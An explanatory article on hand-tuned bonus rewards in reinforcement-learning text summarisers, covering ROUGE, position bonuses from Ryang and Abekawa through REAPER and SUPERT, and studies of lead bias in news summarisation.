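# Hand-tuned bonus rewards in reinforcement-learning summarisers: setting them and checking whether they distort the objective

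## What a bonus reward is and why designers add one

Automatic summarisation is the task of producing, by computer, a short version of a document that keeps its main content. One way to build a summariser is reinforcement learning: a program tries out many summaries, receives a numerical score for each, and gradually shifts towards the kinds of summary that scored well. A program that learns in this way is an RL summariser, and the score is its reward. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so designers use a stand-in, such as the number of words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. That stand-in is the main reward. A bonus is an extra amount that the designer adds to the main reward when a summary has some chosen feature, for instance a sentence from the opening of the article. A penalty is a negative bonus. In symbols,

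$$R(y) = M(y) + b\,f(y)$$

where $y$ is a summary, $M(y)$ its main reward, $f(y)$ a measure of the feature (often just 1 or 0) and $b$ the size of the bonus. "Hand-tuned" means that a person picks $b$, usually after a few trial runs or by feel.

Two recent papers use bonus rewards. *ReSum* (2026), a training method for language models that summarise as they reason, adds 0.2 to the reward for each summary the model writes unprompted, whether or not its final answer is correct. *I2C-GRPO* (2026), which concerns triaging network-attack alerts rather than summarising, adds 0.05 for a well-formed output and 0.2 for an investigative question. Its designers report that they did not tune either number in a sweep.

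### Summaries and the ROUGE score

An extractive summary copies sentences unchanged from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. In *BANDITSUM*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2018) preferred extraction because it is simpler and faster and more reliably yields grammatical sentences. Today's language models mostly write abstractive summaries. A bonus for including lead sentences (the first few in the source) is easier to define for extraction, because the position of each chosen sentence determines whether the summary earns the bonus.

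The traditional main reward is ROUGE, a family of scores that measure word overlap between a summary and a human-written reference summary. Suppose the reference is "The council closed the old bridge on Monday" and the program produces the candidate "The council will repair the bridge". They share four words ("the" twice, "council" and "bridge"), out of eight in the reference (a recall of 0.50) and six in the candidate (a precision of 0.67). ROUGE-1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 0.57. ROUGE-2 does the same calculation with pairs of neighbouring words; only "the council" matches, so the score is 0.17. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed, and here it is also 0.57. Dong and colleagues used the plain average of the three scores as their reward, which for this candidate would be 0.44.

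The summary "The council opened the old bridge on Monday" shares seven of its eight words with the reference and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.88, but it means the opposite.

### The training loop

The policy is the learned rule that gives each possible choice or summary its probability. In each round of training the program draws some summaries at random according to those probabilities, the reward function scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. Dong and colleagues drew 20 summaries of one document per update and changed the network in the direction

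$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\bigl(R_i-\bar r\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i\mid d)$$

Here $d$ is the document, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and the term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes summary $y_i$ more probable. The bracket sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Its second term, $\bar r$, is a baseline, which is needed because ROUGE is never negative, so without one every sampled summary would gain probability, including the poor ones. Dong and colleagues used the score of the summary to which the current policy assigns the highest probability as the baseline, and found that models trained without a baseline scored about two ROUGE points lower.

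If the baseline is 0.40 and two sampled summaries score 0.42 and 0.38, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. If the designer then adds a bonus of 0.05 for including the article's opening sentence, and only the second summary includes it, that summary's total rises to 0.43. Training now raises its probability more than the first's.

Recent language-model training often takes the baseline from the samples themselves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, for mathematical problems. The program samples a group of outputs for the same question (64 in that work) and replaces each reward $r_i$ by

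$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

that is, its distance from the group's mean reward divided by the group's spread. This step is group normalisation. One consequence, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) spells out, is that a group whose outputs nearly all receive the same score contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of the outputs were wrong. For a summariser with a bonus this cuts in an awkward direction: where the main reward ties, the bonus may be the only difference left to learn from.

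Many training runs also include a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the model that training started from. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward for a summary $y$ of a post $x$ as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

with $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the charge. A summary that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs about $2.3\beta$. The authors gave two purposes for the term. It keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps summaries close to those on which the scoring model had learned to judge. It also holds back whatever a bonus is pushing towards. Not every current run has this brake: *AgentMath* (2025) leaves the KL penalty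 out to encourage exploration.

### One sentence at a time, or the whole summary at once

Designers set up the choice itself in two ways, and the difference matters for lead sentences in particular.

In the sequential set-up, the program decides on each sentence of the document in turn. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, used a network to label each sentence 1 (relevant) or 0, taking the earlier labels into account, and computed the reward only once the summary was complete. A document of $T$ sentences has $2^T$ possible extracts, which is more than a billion for an article of thirty sentences. Abstractive systems also make their choices in sequence, but in smaller units. The policy of Stiennon and colleagues chose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and received the reward for the finished text.

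Dong and colleagues scored a whole summary as a single choice. They treated summarising as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which a program receives a context, picks one action and collects its reward, with no later steps. The context is the document, and the action is an ordered selection of a fixed number of sentences. Their experiments used three, which gives 24,360 possible selections for the thirty-sentence article. The network gives each sentence an "affinity" between 0 and 1. The program then draws three sentences without replacement, with chances roughly proportional to affinity, so no sentence is considered before any other.

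Their reason was that deciding in document order tilts a summariser towards early sentences even without a bonus. To test this, they ordered 1,000 articles by where the best summary sentences fell and kept the 50 earliest and the 50 latest. On each set they trained their own bandit system and a sequential one from scratch, ten times each. Their bandit system learned faster on both sets and had a marked advantage on the articles whose good sentences came late. The sets were tiny and the models were evaluated on the same articles they trained on, so the result is better evidence of how readily each method finds late sentences than of how well it would summarise new articles. Still, a designer who adds a lead bonus to a sequential summariser may be rewarding a tendency the program already has.

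The set-up also determines when a bonus can be given. A sequential summariser can receive it as soon as it picks a sentence, whereas a bandit summariser receives one total reward that includes the bonus.

### Objective, reward and metric

The intended objective, the main reward and the metric are easy to confuse. The intended objective is what the designer wants from the summaries, whether or not a formula captures it. The main reward is the score used in place of that objective during training. The metric is the number the designer reports at the end.

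Stiennon and colleagues were unusually careful to separate the objective, the reward and the metric. Their objective, stated in words, was to produce the best possible summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, where a good summary conveys the original post faithfully to someone who reads only the summary. Their main reward came from a model trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. Their main metric was the share of summaries that human judges preferred to the reference. Narayan and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used ROUGE as both the main reward and a metric, though both teams added human evaluations.

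Using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric can hide a failure. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained one version of their summariser on ROUGE alone and had five people rate each of its summaries of 100 news articles. That version had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L of the models they compared, but its summaries were the least readable, often with short, truncated sentences towards the end. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE in both roles probably amplifies its flaws.

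*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured how well ROUGE matches human ratings. Across 2,500 human-rated summaries of 500 news articles, the rank correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29 for the three variants described above. Of the summaries with good ROUGE scores, well under half also had good human ratings. This matters because an RL summariser learns from scores on single summaries. ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems, where scores are averaged over many documents.

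A bonus changes only the reward, but the case for adding one depends entirely on the objective and the metric. A rise in total reward is therefore not evidence that the bonus works. For example, suppose a summariser gets a bonus of 0.05 for including an article's opening sentence, and it goes from including that sentence for half of all articles to including it for every one. Its average total reward rises by 0.025 even if the summaries are no better overall.

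### Four reasons for a bonus

The most common engineering reason for adding a bonus reward is that the main reward arrives too late to learn from. A single score at the end of a long output gives little indication of which choices earned it, and if nearly all early attempts score badly, the program has few good ones to learn from. *DeepSeekMath* raised the first problem for mathematics and also tried scoring each reasoning step. *MaxIM* (2026), an RL summariser, addresses the second with an extra reward that steers early training towards informative, grounded summaries. The weight on this reward starts at 1 and fades to zero partway through training, so later updates use only the task's own reward.

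A designer may also add a bonus based on knowledge of the genre. News reporters put the main facts first, so copying an article's first three sentences is a strong method by itself. In a comparison by Dong and colleagues, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 40.0 on a standard news collection, against 41.5 for their trained system. A designer can therefore add a bonus for lead sentences, and an RL summariser from 2012 already had one for sentence position.

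Sometimes the main reward doesn't measure a quality that readers care about. As the example of the council and its bridge showed, ROUGE scores barely change when a summary's meaning is reversed. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), Pasunuru and Bansal trained with two rewards in addition to ROUGE. One gave extra weight to words and phrases that a classifier had marked as important. The other was high when a second classifier labelled the summary as following logically from the reference.

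Or the main reward may invite an output that nobody wants. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a summariser that condenses the working memory of AI agents. Its main reward, $Q(S)$, measures how well a language model can reconstruct hidden parts of the agent's history from the summary $S$. The surest way to score well on that is to leave almost everything in, so the designers subtract a charge for length:

$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

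The penalty is $\lambda$ for a summary that fills its whole length budget $L_{\max}$, and half that for one that fills half. This penalty is easier to justify than most bonuses because brevity is part of what people want from a summary. A bonus for lead sentences is less direct, since a lead sentence is only likely to contain something worth including.

That difference is lost in training, because the training procedure receives only one number and raises it by any available means. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces as well as for winning. It might find a way to take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". They advise using the reward to express what the designer wants achieved and putting knowledge about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the initial policy. A lead-sentence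 bonus goes against that advice. The designer means it as a hint about where important content tends to be, but 0.05 for an opening sentence counts as much as 0.05 of ROUGE, even when the article opens with an anecdote. A fixed bonus for lead sentences also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, a special form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions.

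## A worked case: the position bonus in the first RL summarisers

Ryang and Abekawa (2012) described the method in *Framework of Automatic Text Summarization Using Reinforcement Learning* as the first use of reinforcement learning to summarise text. Their reward included a bonus for sentences near the top of an article, and it is short enough to analyse by hand. They also compared their program with an exact solver, which found the summaries with the highest possible reward. Those summaries had worse ROUGE scores than the program's own.

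Their material came from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation contests begun in 2001 by the US standards institute NIST. Each input was a cluster of ten news articles on one topic, and a summary could fill at most 665 bytes, or roughly 110 English words. The program built an extractive summary step by step, either adding a sentence from any of the ten articles or stopping. It received a reward only when it stopped, which was the summary's score, or −1 if the summary was too long. The score needed no human-written reference, so the program could learn from scratch on each cluster, with 300 practice summaries before the final one.

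### What each sentence earned

The score of a summary $S$ of a cluster $D$ was

$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}0.9\left(\text{Sim}(i,D)+\frac{1}{\text{Pos}(i)}\right)-\sum_{i<j}0.1\,\text{Sim}(i,j)$$

Sim is cosine similarity, which compares two texts by their weighted word counts. It is 0 when they share no counted words and 1 when their words occur in the same proportions. Pos is the sentence's position in its own article, counting from 1. In the previous section's terms, the main reward is similarity to the cluster minus overlap between chosen sentences, the feature is 1/position, and the bonus size $b$ is 0.9.

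An article's first sentence receives 0.9 for position alone, its second 0.45 and its tenth 0.09. Similarity adds at most 0.9, and only when a sentence's word proportions match those of the whole cluster. An opening sentence with a similarity of 0.2 would receive 0.9 × (0.2 + 1) = 1.08, while a tenth sentence with a similarity of 0.6 would receive 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.63. Before any penalty for overlap, a tenth sentence beats an opening sentence only if its similarity is more than 0.9 higher, which in practice never happens.

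Ryang and Abekawa did not report which sentences the highest-scoring summaries contained, so what follows is inferred from the formula. A cluster of ten articles has ten opening sentences, each of which gets 0.9 for its position. The bonus does not depend on sentence length, so two 100-byte openings get 1.8 in total, while one 200-byte opening gets 0.9. The 665-byte limit therefore favours several short openings over one or two long ones.

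The overlap penalty does little to stop this. Articles about the same event often open with the same fact, but the penalty for two identical sentences is only 0.1. Even if all ten openings were identical and fitted into the summary, the tenth would lose 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for overlap, exactly what it gained from position.

However, a typical highest-scoring summary probably held no more than three openings. Four would score at least 3.0 even if they were identical (3.6 for position, minus 0.6 for the six overlapping pairs), and similarity would add more, but the axis on Ryang and Abekawa's plot of the solver's average score ends at 3.0. Three is also about how many fit if an opening takes 200 bytes.

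### Where the numbers came from

Ryang and Abekawa modelled the score on the one in McDonald's *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization*, a 2007 paper that compared ways to search for the best set of sentences and involved no learning. McDonald's stated reasons for adding similarity and 1/position were that the choice was simple and that the test documents were news stories. Nobody had fitted the 1/position curve to data, so its drop by half between the first sentence and the second comes from the choice of formula.

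Ryang and Abekawa added the weights 0.9 and 0.1. They set them using the 30 clusters of DUC2003, along with the schedule that makes the program's choices less random during training. They wanted the program to converge and come close to the exact maximum of the score, and did not set the weights according to whether the summaries improved.

That is a weak way to choose a weight, because the weight is part of the score, and changing it changes both the highest possible score and how close the program gets to it. A weight of 0.9 makes the overlap penalty small, so the score is nearly a plain sum over sentences, which a simple learner can handle well. The procedure may have favoured 0.9 because that weight made the score easy to maximise.

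It also could not have shown whether the position bonus was the right size. The 0.9 multiplies both similarity and 1/position, so changing it keeps their relative weights at one to one, as in McDonald's formula.

### Higher score, lower ROUGE

Ryang and Abekawa tested their program on the 50 clusters of DUC2004. They ran it ten times, with slightly different results each time, and compared the average with two other ways of maximising much the same score. These were greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the best remaining sentence, and integer linear programming, an exact method.

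| Method | Score reached | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | lowest | 0.306 | 0.064 |
| RL summariser | middle | 0.390 | 0.095 |
| Exact solver | highest possible | 0.347 | 0.075 |

The RL summariser beats greedy selection on both the score and ROUGE. The exact solver achieves a higher score than the RL summariser, but its ROUGE-1 is more than four points lower on the usual scale of 100, a statistically significant difference. This looks like over-optimisation, in which further gains in the training reward come with losses on what the designer wants. The evidence is indirect, though, because the table compares three search methods rather than one program at three stages of training, and the paper has no human evaluation.

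Ryang and Abekawa's good result depended on their learning algorithm not reaching the maximum. A better algorithm that reached it would presumably have produced summaries like the solver's.

Ryang and Abekawa's explanation is based on how the program represented a draft summary. It reduced each draft to 104 numbers: a yes or no for each of the cluster's 100 most important words, the share of those words covered, a measure of repetition, the length, and the sum of 1/position over the chosen sentences. Two drafts with the same numbers had the same estimated value, however different their actual scores. The program therefore learned to aim for groups of drafts that scored well on average. Suppose one group holds drafts scoring 2.8 and 1.2, and another holds drafts scoring 2.3 and 2.1. The solver picks the draft scoring 2.8, while the program picks the second group, whose average is 2.2 against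 2.0. If the 2.8 came from a quirk of the formula, the program avoids that draft because it cannot distinguish it from the one scoring 1.2. Ryang and Abekawa concluded that grouping can lead to good summaries with low scores, since nobody has a "genuine score function".

A 2009 method in their comparison also reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.390, which fits this account. It involves no learning and tries to cover as many important units of content as possible. Most of the 104 numbers in the program's description measure coverage of important words, so the description may have steered the program towards broad coverage, which raises ROUGE scores, even though the program's own score has no term for coverage. Ryang and Abekawa did not test this. The description also included the position sum, so the program could learn the bonus directly but had to estimate similarity from word coverage.

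Rioux, Hasan and Chali (2014) argued instead, in *Fear the REAPER*, that a reward has room for improvement if maximising it exactly gives worse summaries than a program that misses the maximum. Both explanations could be true, since the reward could be faulty and the grouping could have protected the program from the fault.

Neither explanation shows that the position bonus was at fault. Nobody tested this by removing 1/position, rerunning the solver and the learner, and checking whether the gap closed. Other parts of the score could have produced the same result. The overlap penalty was tiny, so the solver's summaries may have been repetitive. The similarity measure may have favoured the wrong sentences. McDonald had also warned that when relevance and overlap are on badly matched scales, the best-scoring summary can consist of a few very long sentences or many very short ones. To reduce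 this problem, McDonald replaced each raw score with its distance from the mean in standard deviations, a step that Ryang and Abekawa do not describe.

McDonald's results are evidence against blaming position alone. With the same two terms, similarity and 1/position, an exact solver did slightly better than greedy selection at every length tested on DUC2002. For 100-word summaries, its ROUGE-1 was 34.6 against 33.5, and a faster approximate method reached 34.8. Finding the exact maximum of a score with a position term did no visible harm there. However, McDonald's version differed in other ways besides scale. It gave relevance and overlap equal weight and searched only the 100 most relevant sentences.

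*Multi-Document Summarization by Maximizing Informative Content-Words* (Yih, Goodman and colleagues, 2007) used the same DUC2004 test. It scored words using only their frequency and position, then looked for the set of sentences with the highest total, and reported the best ROUGE-1 on that test up to then. Position information can evidently work well when combined with thorough maximisation. But Yih and colleagues attached the scores to words, whereas Ryang and Abekawa gave a fixed bonus for each sentence. The problem may come from giving the bonus per sentence, from its size, or from another part of the formula.

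### REAPER keeps the bonus and changes everything around it

Rioux and colleagues tried to improve the reward in their system, REAPER. They kept the 1/position term and the 0.9, but replaced cosine similarity with a weighted sum of ROUGE-style overlaps between a sentence and the source articles. Matching pairs of neighbouring words had weight 4. Single words, runs of three words, runs of four words and the longest common sequence each had weight 1.

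They cited the 0.9 as a value that Ryang and Abekawa had determined by experiment. It was, but that experiment used a different similarity measure and aimed at convergence. The new measure had a different scale, so the same value gave a different balance.

By a rough calculation, the change made the opening bonus larger relative to the maximum similarity. The new overlaps are recalls, with the source articles in place of a reference summary. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) gives the average length of a DUC2004 article as 587 words, so a 25-word sentence can match at most about 4% of an average article's words. On the usual definition of recall, even if every phrase in that sentence appeared in all ten articles, its total similarity would be just under 0.3, and real sentences would have far less. The opening bonus is still 1 before weighting, which is more than three times that maximum.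 Under the 2012 formula, the bonus and the similarity had the same maximum.

The overlap penalty probably grew too. If the new formula applies to pairs of sentences in the same way, two identical sentences have a similarity of 8, the sum of the five weights, and incur a penalty of 0.8 instead of 0.1. That would discourage selecting several near-identical opening sentences. Rioux and colleagues noted that users could adjust the five weights and left that to future work, but they did not discuss how the weights affected the position term.

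With the learning algorithm and the 104-number description of a draft unchanged from 2012, the new reward raised ROUGE-1 from 0.390 to 0.403 and ROUGE-2 from 0.095 to 0.114. With REAPER's own description, which left out the position sum, ROUGE-1 averaged 0.398 over ten runs. The first comparison shows that the reward as a whole mattered, but it cannot separate the effects of better similarity, a relatively larger position bonus and a heavier penalty for repetition.

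The size of the bonus changed again when Rioux and colleagues adapted the reward to summaries that answer a query. They gave similarity to the query a weight of 0.9, a value they called arbitrary, and the entire old score a weight of 0.1. An opening sentence now received 0.09 for its position, a tenth of the previous amount. On DUC2006, the adapted system scored higher than a similarly adapted 2012 system but well below the contest's best entry.

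The human evaluation was too small to reveal a distortion. Three native speakers of English rated four randomly chosen DUC2004 summaries from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.42 for focus to 4.00 for clarity of reference, with 3.67 for relevance to the source. The raters saw no summaries from another system, so we can't tell whether 3.67 was good for these clusters. They also disagreed with each other, with individual averages for focus of 4.50, 3.50 and 2.25.

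The paper includes only one summary, about famine in North Korea. Its five complete sentences all read like the openings of news stories, with phrases such as "officials said Tuesday" near the end. Four describe hunger or its effects. The fifth reports that a South Korean businessman plans to visit with a gift of 501 cattle, and it could have been chosen more for its position than its content, though one example proves little. The summary also runs to more than 1,000 characters, well over the limit of 665 bytes. Rioux and colleagues stripped common words and word endings before summarising and restored them afterwards, so the limit probably applied to the stripped text. Longer summaries match more of a reference, which may have helped REAPER's ROUGE scores if the 2012 summaries were shorter.

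Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019) later tested both rewards as a whole in *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, measuring how closely each reward's ranking of possible summaries matched a ranking by ROUGE. On DUC2004, the rank correlation was 0.145 for the 2012 reward and 0.372 for REAPER's. A measure with no position term, which only compares the word frequencies of the summary and the articles, reached 0.570. The 2012 reward was a poor guide to ROUGE, although the figure depends on the set-up. In *APRIL*, which used a different mix of ROUGE scores and different sample summaries, its correlation was 0.304.

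If the rough calculation above is right, REAPER gave position more relative weight than its predecessor did and still ranked summaries better. Position is therefore less likely to have been the main problem with the 2012 reward. The bonus may still have done harm, since a better similarity measure could have outweighed it.

### Other rewards for position

The only published RL summarisers that appear to have a separate bonus for lead sentences are those that inherited the 1/position term. None appears to have set the bonus's size from a pilot study (a few small training runs before the full one). Three systems come close in different ways.

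*APRIL* reused the 2012 score as a starting guess. It showed pairs of summaries to a user (simulated in most of the experiments), learned a score from the answers, and combined it with the 2012 score. Based on "some preliminary experiments", Gao and colleagues gave the learned score a weight of 0.3 after ten answers and 0.7 after a hundred, with the remaining weight going to the 2012 score, including its position bonus. These preliminary experiments are the closest thing to a pilot study in this line of work, but they set the weight of the whole 2012 score, not that of the position bonus within it. Gao and colleagues expected a more systematic search to find better values.

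The inherited 2012 score was still useful. A ranking learned from only ten answers did no better than the 2012 ranking. Training on the 2012 score alone gave a ROUGE-1 of 0.372 on DUC2004, and adding ten answers from an error-free simulated user raised it to 0.410. A year later, the same three researchers warned in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) that imprecise rewards, whether hand-made formulas or ROUGE, can "severely mislead" an RL summariser.

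In *SUPERT*, Gao, Zhao and Eger (2020) built position into the main reward. They used the first 10 or 15 sentences of each article in a cluster in place of a human-written reference, and rewarded a summary for being close to them in meaning. A summary could earn this reward with sentences from anywhere in an article if they had the same content. The articles averaged 24 sentences, so the first 10 or 15 covered roughly half of each one, a much looser preference for early sentences than 1/position.

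They had a better reason for their number than the 2012 team, because they chose it by how well the resulting scores agreed with human ratings of summaries. On the first of two test collections, the rank correlation was 0.408 with the first three sentences, 0.455 with the first ten and 0.450 with the first fifteen. Ten random sentences gave 0.228, so sentence position clearly mattered. The full articles, a fairer comparison, gave 0.428, so concentrating on the early sentences added about 0.03.

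When they trained an RL summariser on this reward, its ROUGE-1 on the two collections was 0.376 and 0.380, compared with 0.348 and 0.360 with REAPER's reward. They chose ten sentences for one collection and fifteen for the other because those numbers did best on those same collections, which biases the result slightly upward. They also left human evaluation of the trained summariser's output to future work, so the human ratings support using the reward to score existing summaries but don't cover the summaries that training on it produced.

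Chali, Hasan and Mojahid (2015), in *A reinforcement learning formulation to the complex question answering problem*, kept position out of the reward. After inspecting their documents by hand, they marked the first three and last three sentences of each document with a 1 and the rest with a 0, and gave the program this mark as one of many inputs. The reward was similarity to human-written summaries minus overlap with the sentences already chosen, and training set the weight on the mark. The mark still reflected their hunch that beginnings and endings matter, but choosing an opening sentence earned no reward in itself, and training could lower the weight if the hunch was wrong.

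## Decide whether lead sentences deserve a reward

News articles conventionally put the main facts first, in a structure called the inverted pyramid. *Learning to Balance Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, 2020) gives one article that follows this convention and one that doesn't. A cricket report opens with Bangladesh's 79-run win over Pakistan, the two batsmen who scored centuries and the date of the next match. The human-written summary contains the same facts in nearly the same words. A story about a pizzeria in Indiana opens with "What does it cost you? What do you gain?" and only much later reports the online threat that shut the restaurant.

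A bonus for lead sentences gives the same reward whether or not those sentences hold the important content. Whether it is worth adding depends on how often they do, and on whether the summariser would learn to favour them without it.

### The first three sentences as a summary

News summarisers are usually tested on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 312,000 stories whose bullet-point highlights serve as reference summaries. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of picking three sentences from each article.

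| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 40.06 | 17.53 | 36.18 |
| BANDITSUM, the bandit system of Dong and colleagues | 41.68 | 18.78 | 38.00 |
| Best three sentences, chosen by looking at the reference | 56.53 | 32.65 | 53.12 |

On ROUGE-1, the trained system covers only about a tenth of the distance between copying the opening and the best possible extract.

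Most sentences in the best extracts come from outside the opening. Only 27% come from an article's first three sentences, though that is about three times what random picking would give in articles of this length. The opening still scores well, partly because partial overlap counts towards ROUGE, and an opening usually shares names and key words with the reference even when later sentences match it better.

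### Measuring where the important content is

A designer can check whether the data support a lead bonus before training. Using a sample of documents with human-written summaries, the designer finds the source sentence that shares the most words with each summary sentence, then divides the source sentence's position by the number of sentences in the document. If a summary of a 40-sentence article matches source sentences 2, 5 and 30, the relative positions are 0.05, 0.125 and 0.75. A flat histogram of these values across the sample means that position carries no information, and a peak at the left is evidence for a lead bonus.

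Matching sentence by sentence goes wrong when one summary sentence combines facts from several places. A common alternative is greedy matching, which keeps adding whichever source sentence most improves the ROUGE-1 of the whole selection and stops when nothing helps. To get one number per article, Grenander took the best three-sentence extract, at positions $i$, $j$ and $k$ in an article of $n$ sentences, and calculated

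$$\text{idx} = \frac{i+j+k}{3n}$$

For the example above this is 37/120, or 0.31.

Each genre the summariser will handle needs its own plot, and "news" is too broad to count as one genre. *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization* (Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé, 2018) used greedy matching on three news collections. The second half of the article supplied 31% of the matched sentences in DUC news, 28% in CNN/Daily Mail and 11% in the New York Times.

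Jung, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, ran a quicker check on nine collections. They took as many sentences from the start of each document as its reference summary had, and measured what share of the best extract's sentences these included. In Newsroom, a large news collection, the opening sentences included 37.8%, against 9.0% for random sentences. In XSum, also a news collection, the figures were 8.7% and 8.4%. XSum's reference summaries are single sentences, mostly written by the article's author, and Jung and colleagues concluded that they combine points from several parts of the article. Early sentences also did well for Reddit posts and books, but not for academic papers or meeting minutes. For film scripts, the last sentences did best.

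These plots have two weaknesses. When an article repeats a fact, word matching picks the closest wording, so a match in paragraph nine doesn't prove that the opening left the fact out. The reference summaries also reflect what their writers were asked to produce. If the intended readers want something else, such as the consequences of a court ruling rather than the ruling itself, the plot doesn't show where articles put that information. Reading a few dozen matches by hand will usually reveal both problems.

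### Summarisers learn lead bias without a bonus

Kedzie and colleagues trained twelve combinations of network parts on six collections. They used supervised learning, in which the program imitates labelled extracts, so there was no reward or bonus. On CNN/Daily Mail, 58% of the sentences selected by one typical model came from roughly the first 100 words of the article. Most of the models had no explicit position feature, but they learned where the article began by processing its sentences in order.

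To find out how much the models relied on sentence order, Kedzie and colleagues shuffled the sentences in every training document, retrained the models, and tested them on unshuffled documents. The table gives ROUGE-2 recall as a percentage.

| Collection | Opening only | Trained on normal order | Trained on shuffled order | Best extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
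| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 48.9 |
| DUC news | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 31.8 |
| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Medical papers | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 | 25.0 |

On all three news collections, the model trained on shuffled articles did worse than copying the opening. On CNN/Daily Mail, it still took 35% of its sentences from the opening. Shuffling made no significant difference for Reddit stories and slightly improved the meeting summaries. Order mattered for medical papers, where shuffling lowered the score by 2.8 points. But the opening on its own was a poor summary, so a lead bonus would reward the wrong part of those papers.

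In another experiment, they blanked out all the nouns before training and testing. The score fell by only 0.1 points on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 1.7 for meetings, so the news summariser can't be relying much on what the article is about.

Shuffling also makes an article less coherent, which could explain some of the losses. Grenander and colleagues separated the two effects by training BANDITSUM, a reinforcement-learning summariser, on several altered versions of CNN/Daily Mail and testing each trained model on every version. Scores here are the average of the three ROUGE variants.

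The model trained on normal articles scored 33.9 on normal articles and 20.7 on articles in reverse order. The model trained on reversed articles scored 33.6 on reversed articles and 21.4 on normal ones. Even putting one unrelated sentence at the top of each test article, with the rest left in order, cut the normal model's score to 31.7. A model trained on articles with such an insertion scored 33.4 on the same test, so most of the normal model's loss came from relying on the top position rather than from the damage to the text.

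A model trained on shuffled articles scored between 29.7 and 30.9 on every version. Its scores varied the least, but on normal news it scored three points lower than the model that could use position. Removing lead bias altogether therefore also removes some useful knowledge about news.

### Two attempts to reduce lead bias

In normal training, BANDITSUM took 70% of its summary sentences from the first three sentences of the source text, compared with 27% for the best extracts. Grenander and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this reliance on lead sentences.

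One was to train on shuffled articles for two passes through the data and then on normal articles for two more, in the hope that the program would learn to judge content before it could learn position. The two passes through normal articles were enough to bring the bias back. BANDITSUM's ROUGE-1 didn't change, and its share of lead sentences rose from 69.9% to 70.8%. On RNES, a sequential RL summariser, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.14 and the share hardly moved.

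The other remedy was an auxiliary loss, an extra term that training tries to make small. For each source sentence $s_i$, they calculated its average ROUGE against the reference, $r(s_i)$, and turned these values into shares:

$$P_R(i)=\frac{r(s_i)}{\sum_j r(s_j)}$$

They did the same with BANDITSUM's affinities to get $P_M(i)$. The extra term is the KL divergence between $P_R$ and $P_M$, which is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. Unlike the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, this term pulls the policy towards sentences that match the reference, wherever those sentences appear. They chose its small weight, 0.0095, by a systematic search.

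The share of lead sentences fell to 65.1%, and ROUGE rose by an average of 0.15 points, a small but statistically significant gain. A simpler term, which only discouraged the program from putting all its probability on a few sentences, cut the share slightly further, to 64.8%, but its gain in ROUGE was not significant, so a lower share is not an improvement in itself.

Grenander and colleagues then picked the 100 test articles whose best sentences came earliest, the 100 whose best sentences came latest, and 100 around the median.

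| Method | Early | Median | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 46.17 | 30.90 | 20.18 |
| BANDITSUM | 43.10 | 32.65 | 21.63 |
| BANDITSUM with auxiliary loss | 42.63 | 33.05 | 21.96 |
| Best extract | 50.52 | 47.92 | 42.21 |

The auxiliary loss gained 0.40 points on the median articles and 0.33 on the late ones, but lost 0.47 on the early ones. With 100 articles in each group, differences this small could be due to chance. Copying the opening beat every trained system by a wider margin on the early articles, so a stronger pull towards the lead would have helped there. On the late articles, every system scored only about half as much as the best extract, and a fixed lead bonus would pull summaries towards the opening there too.

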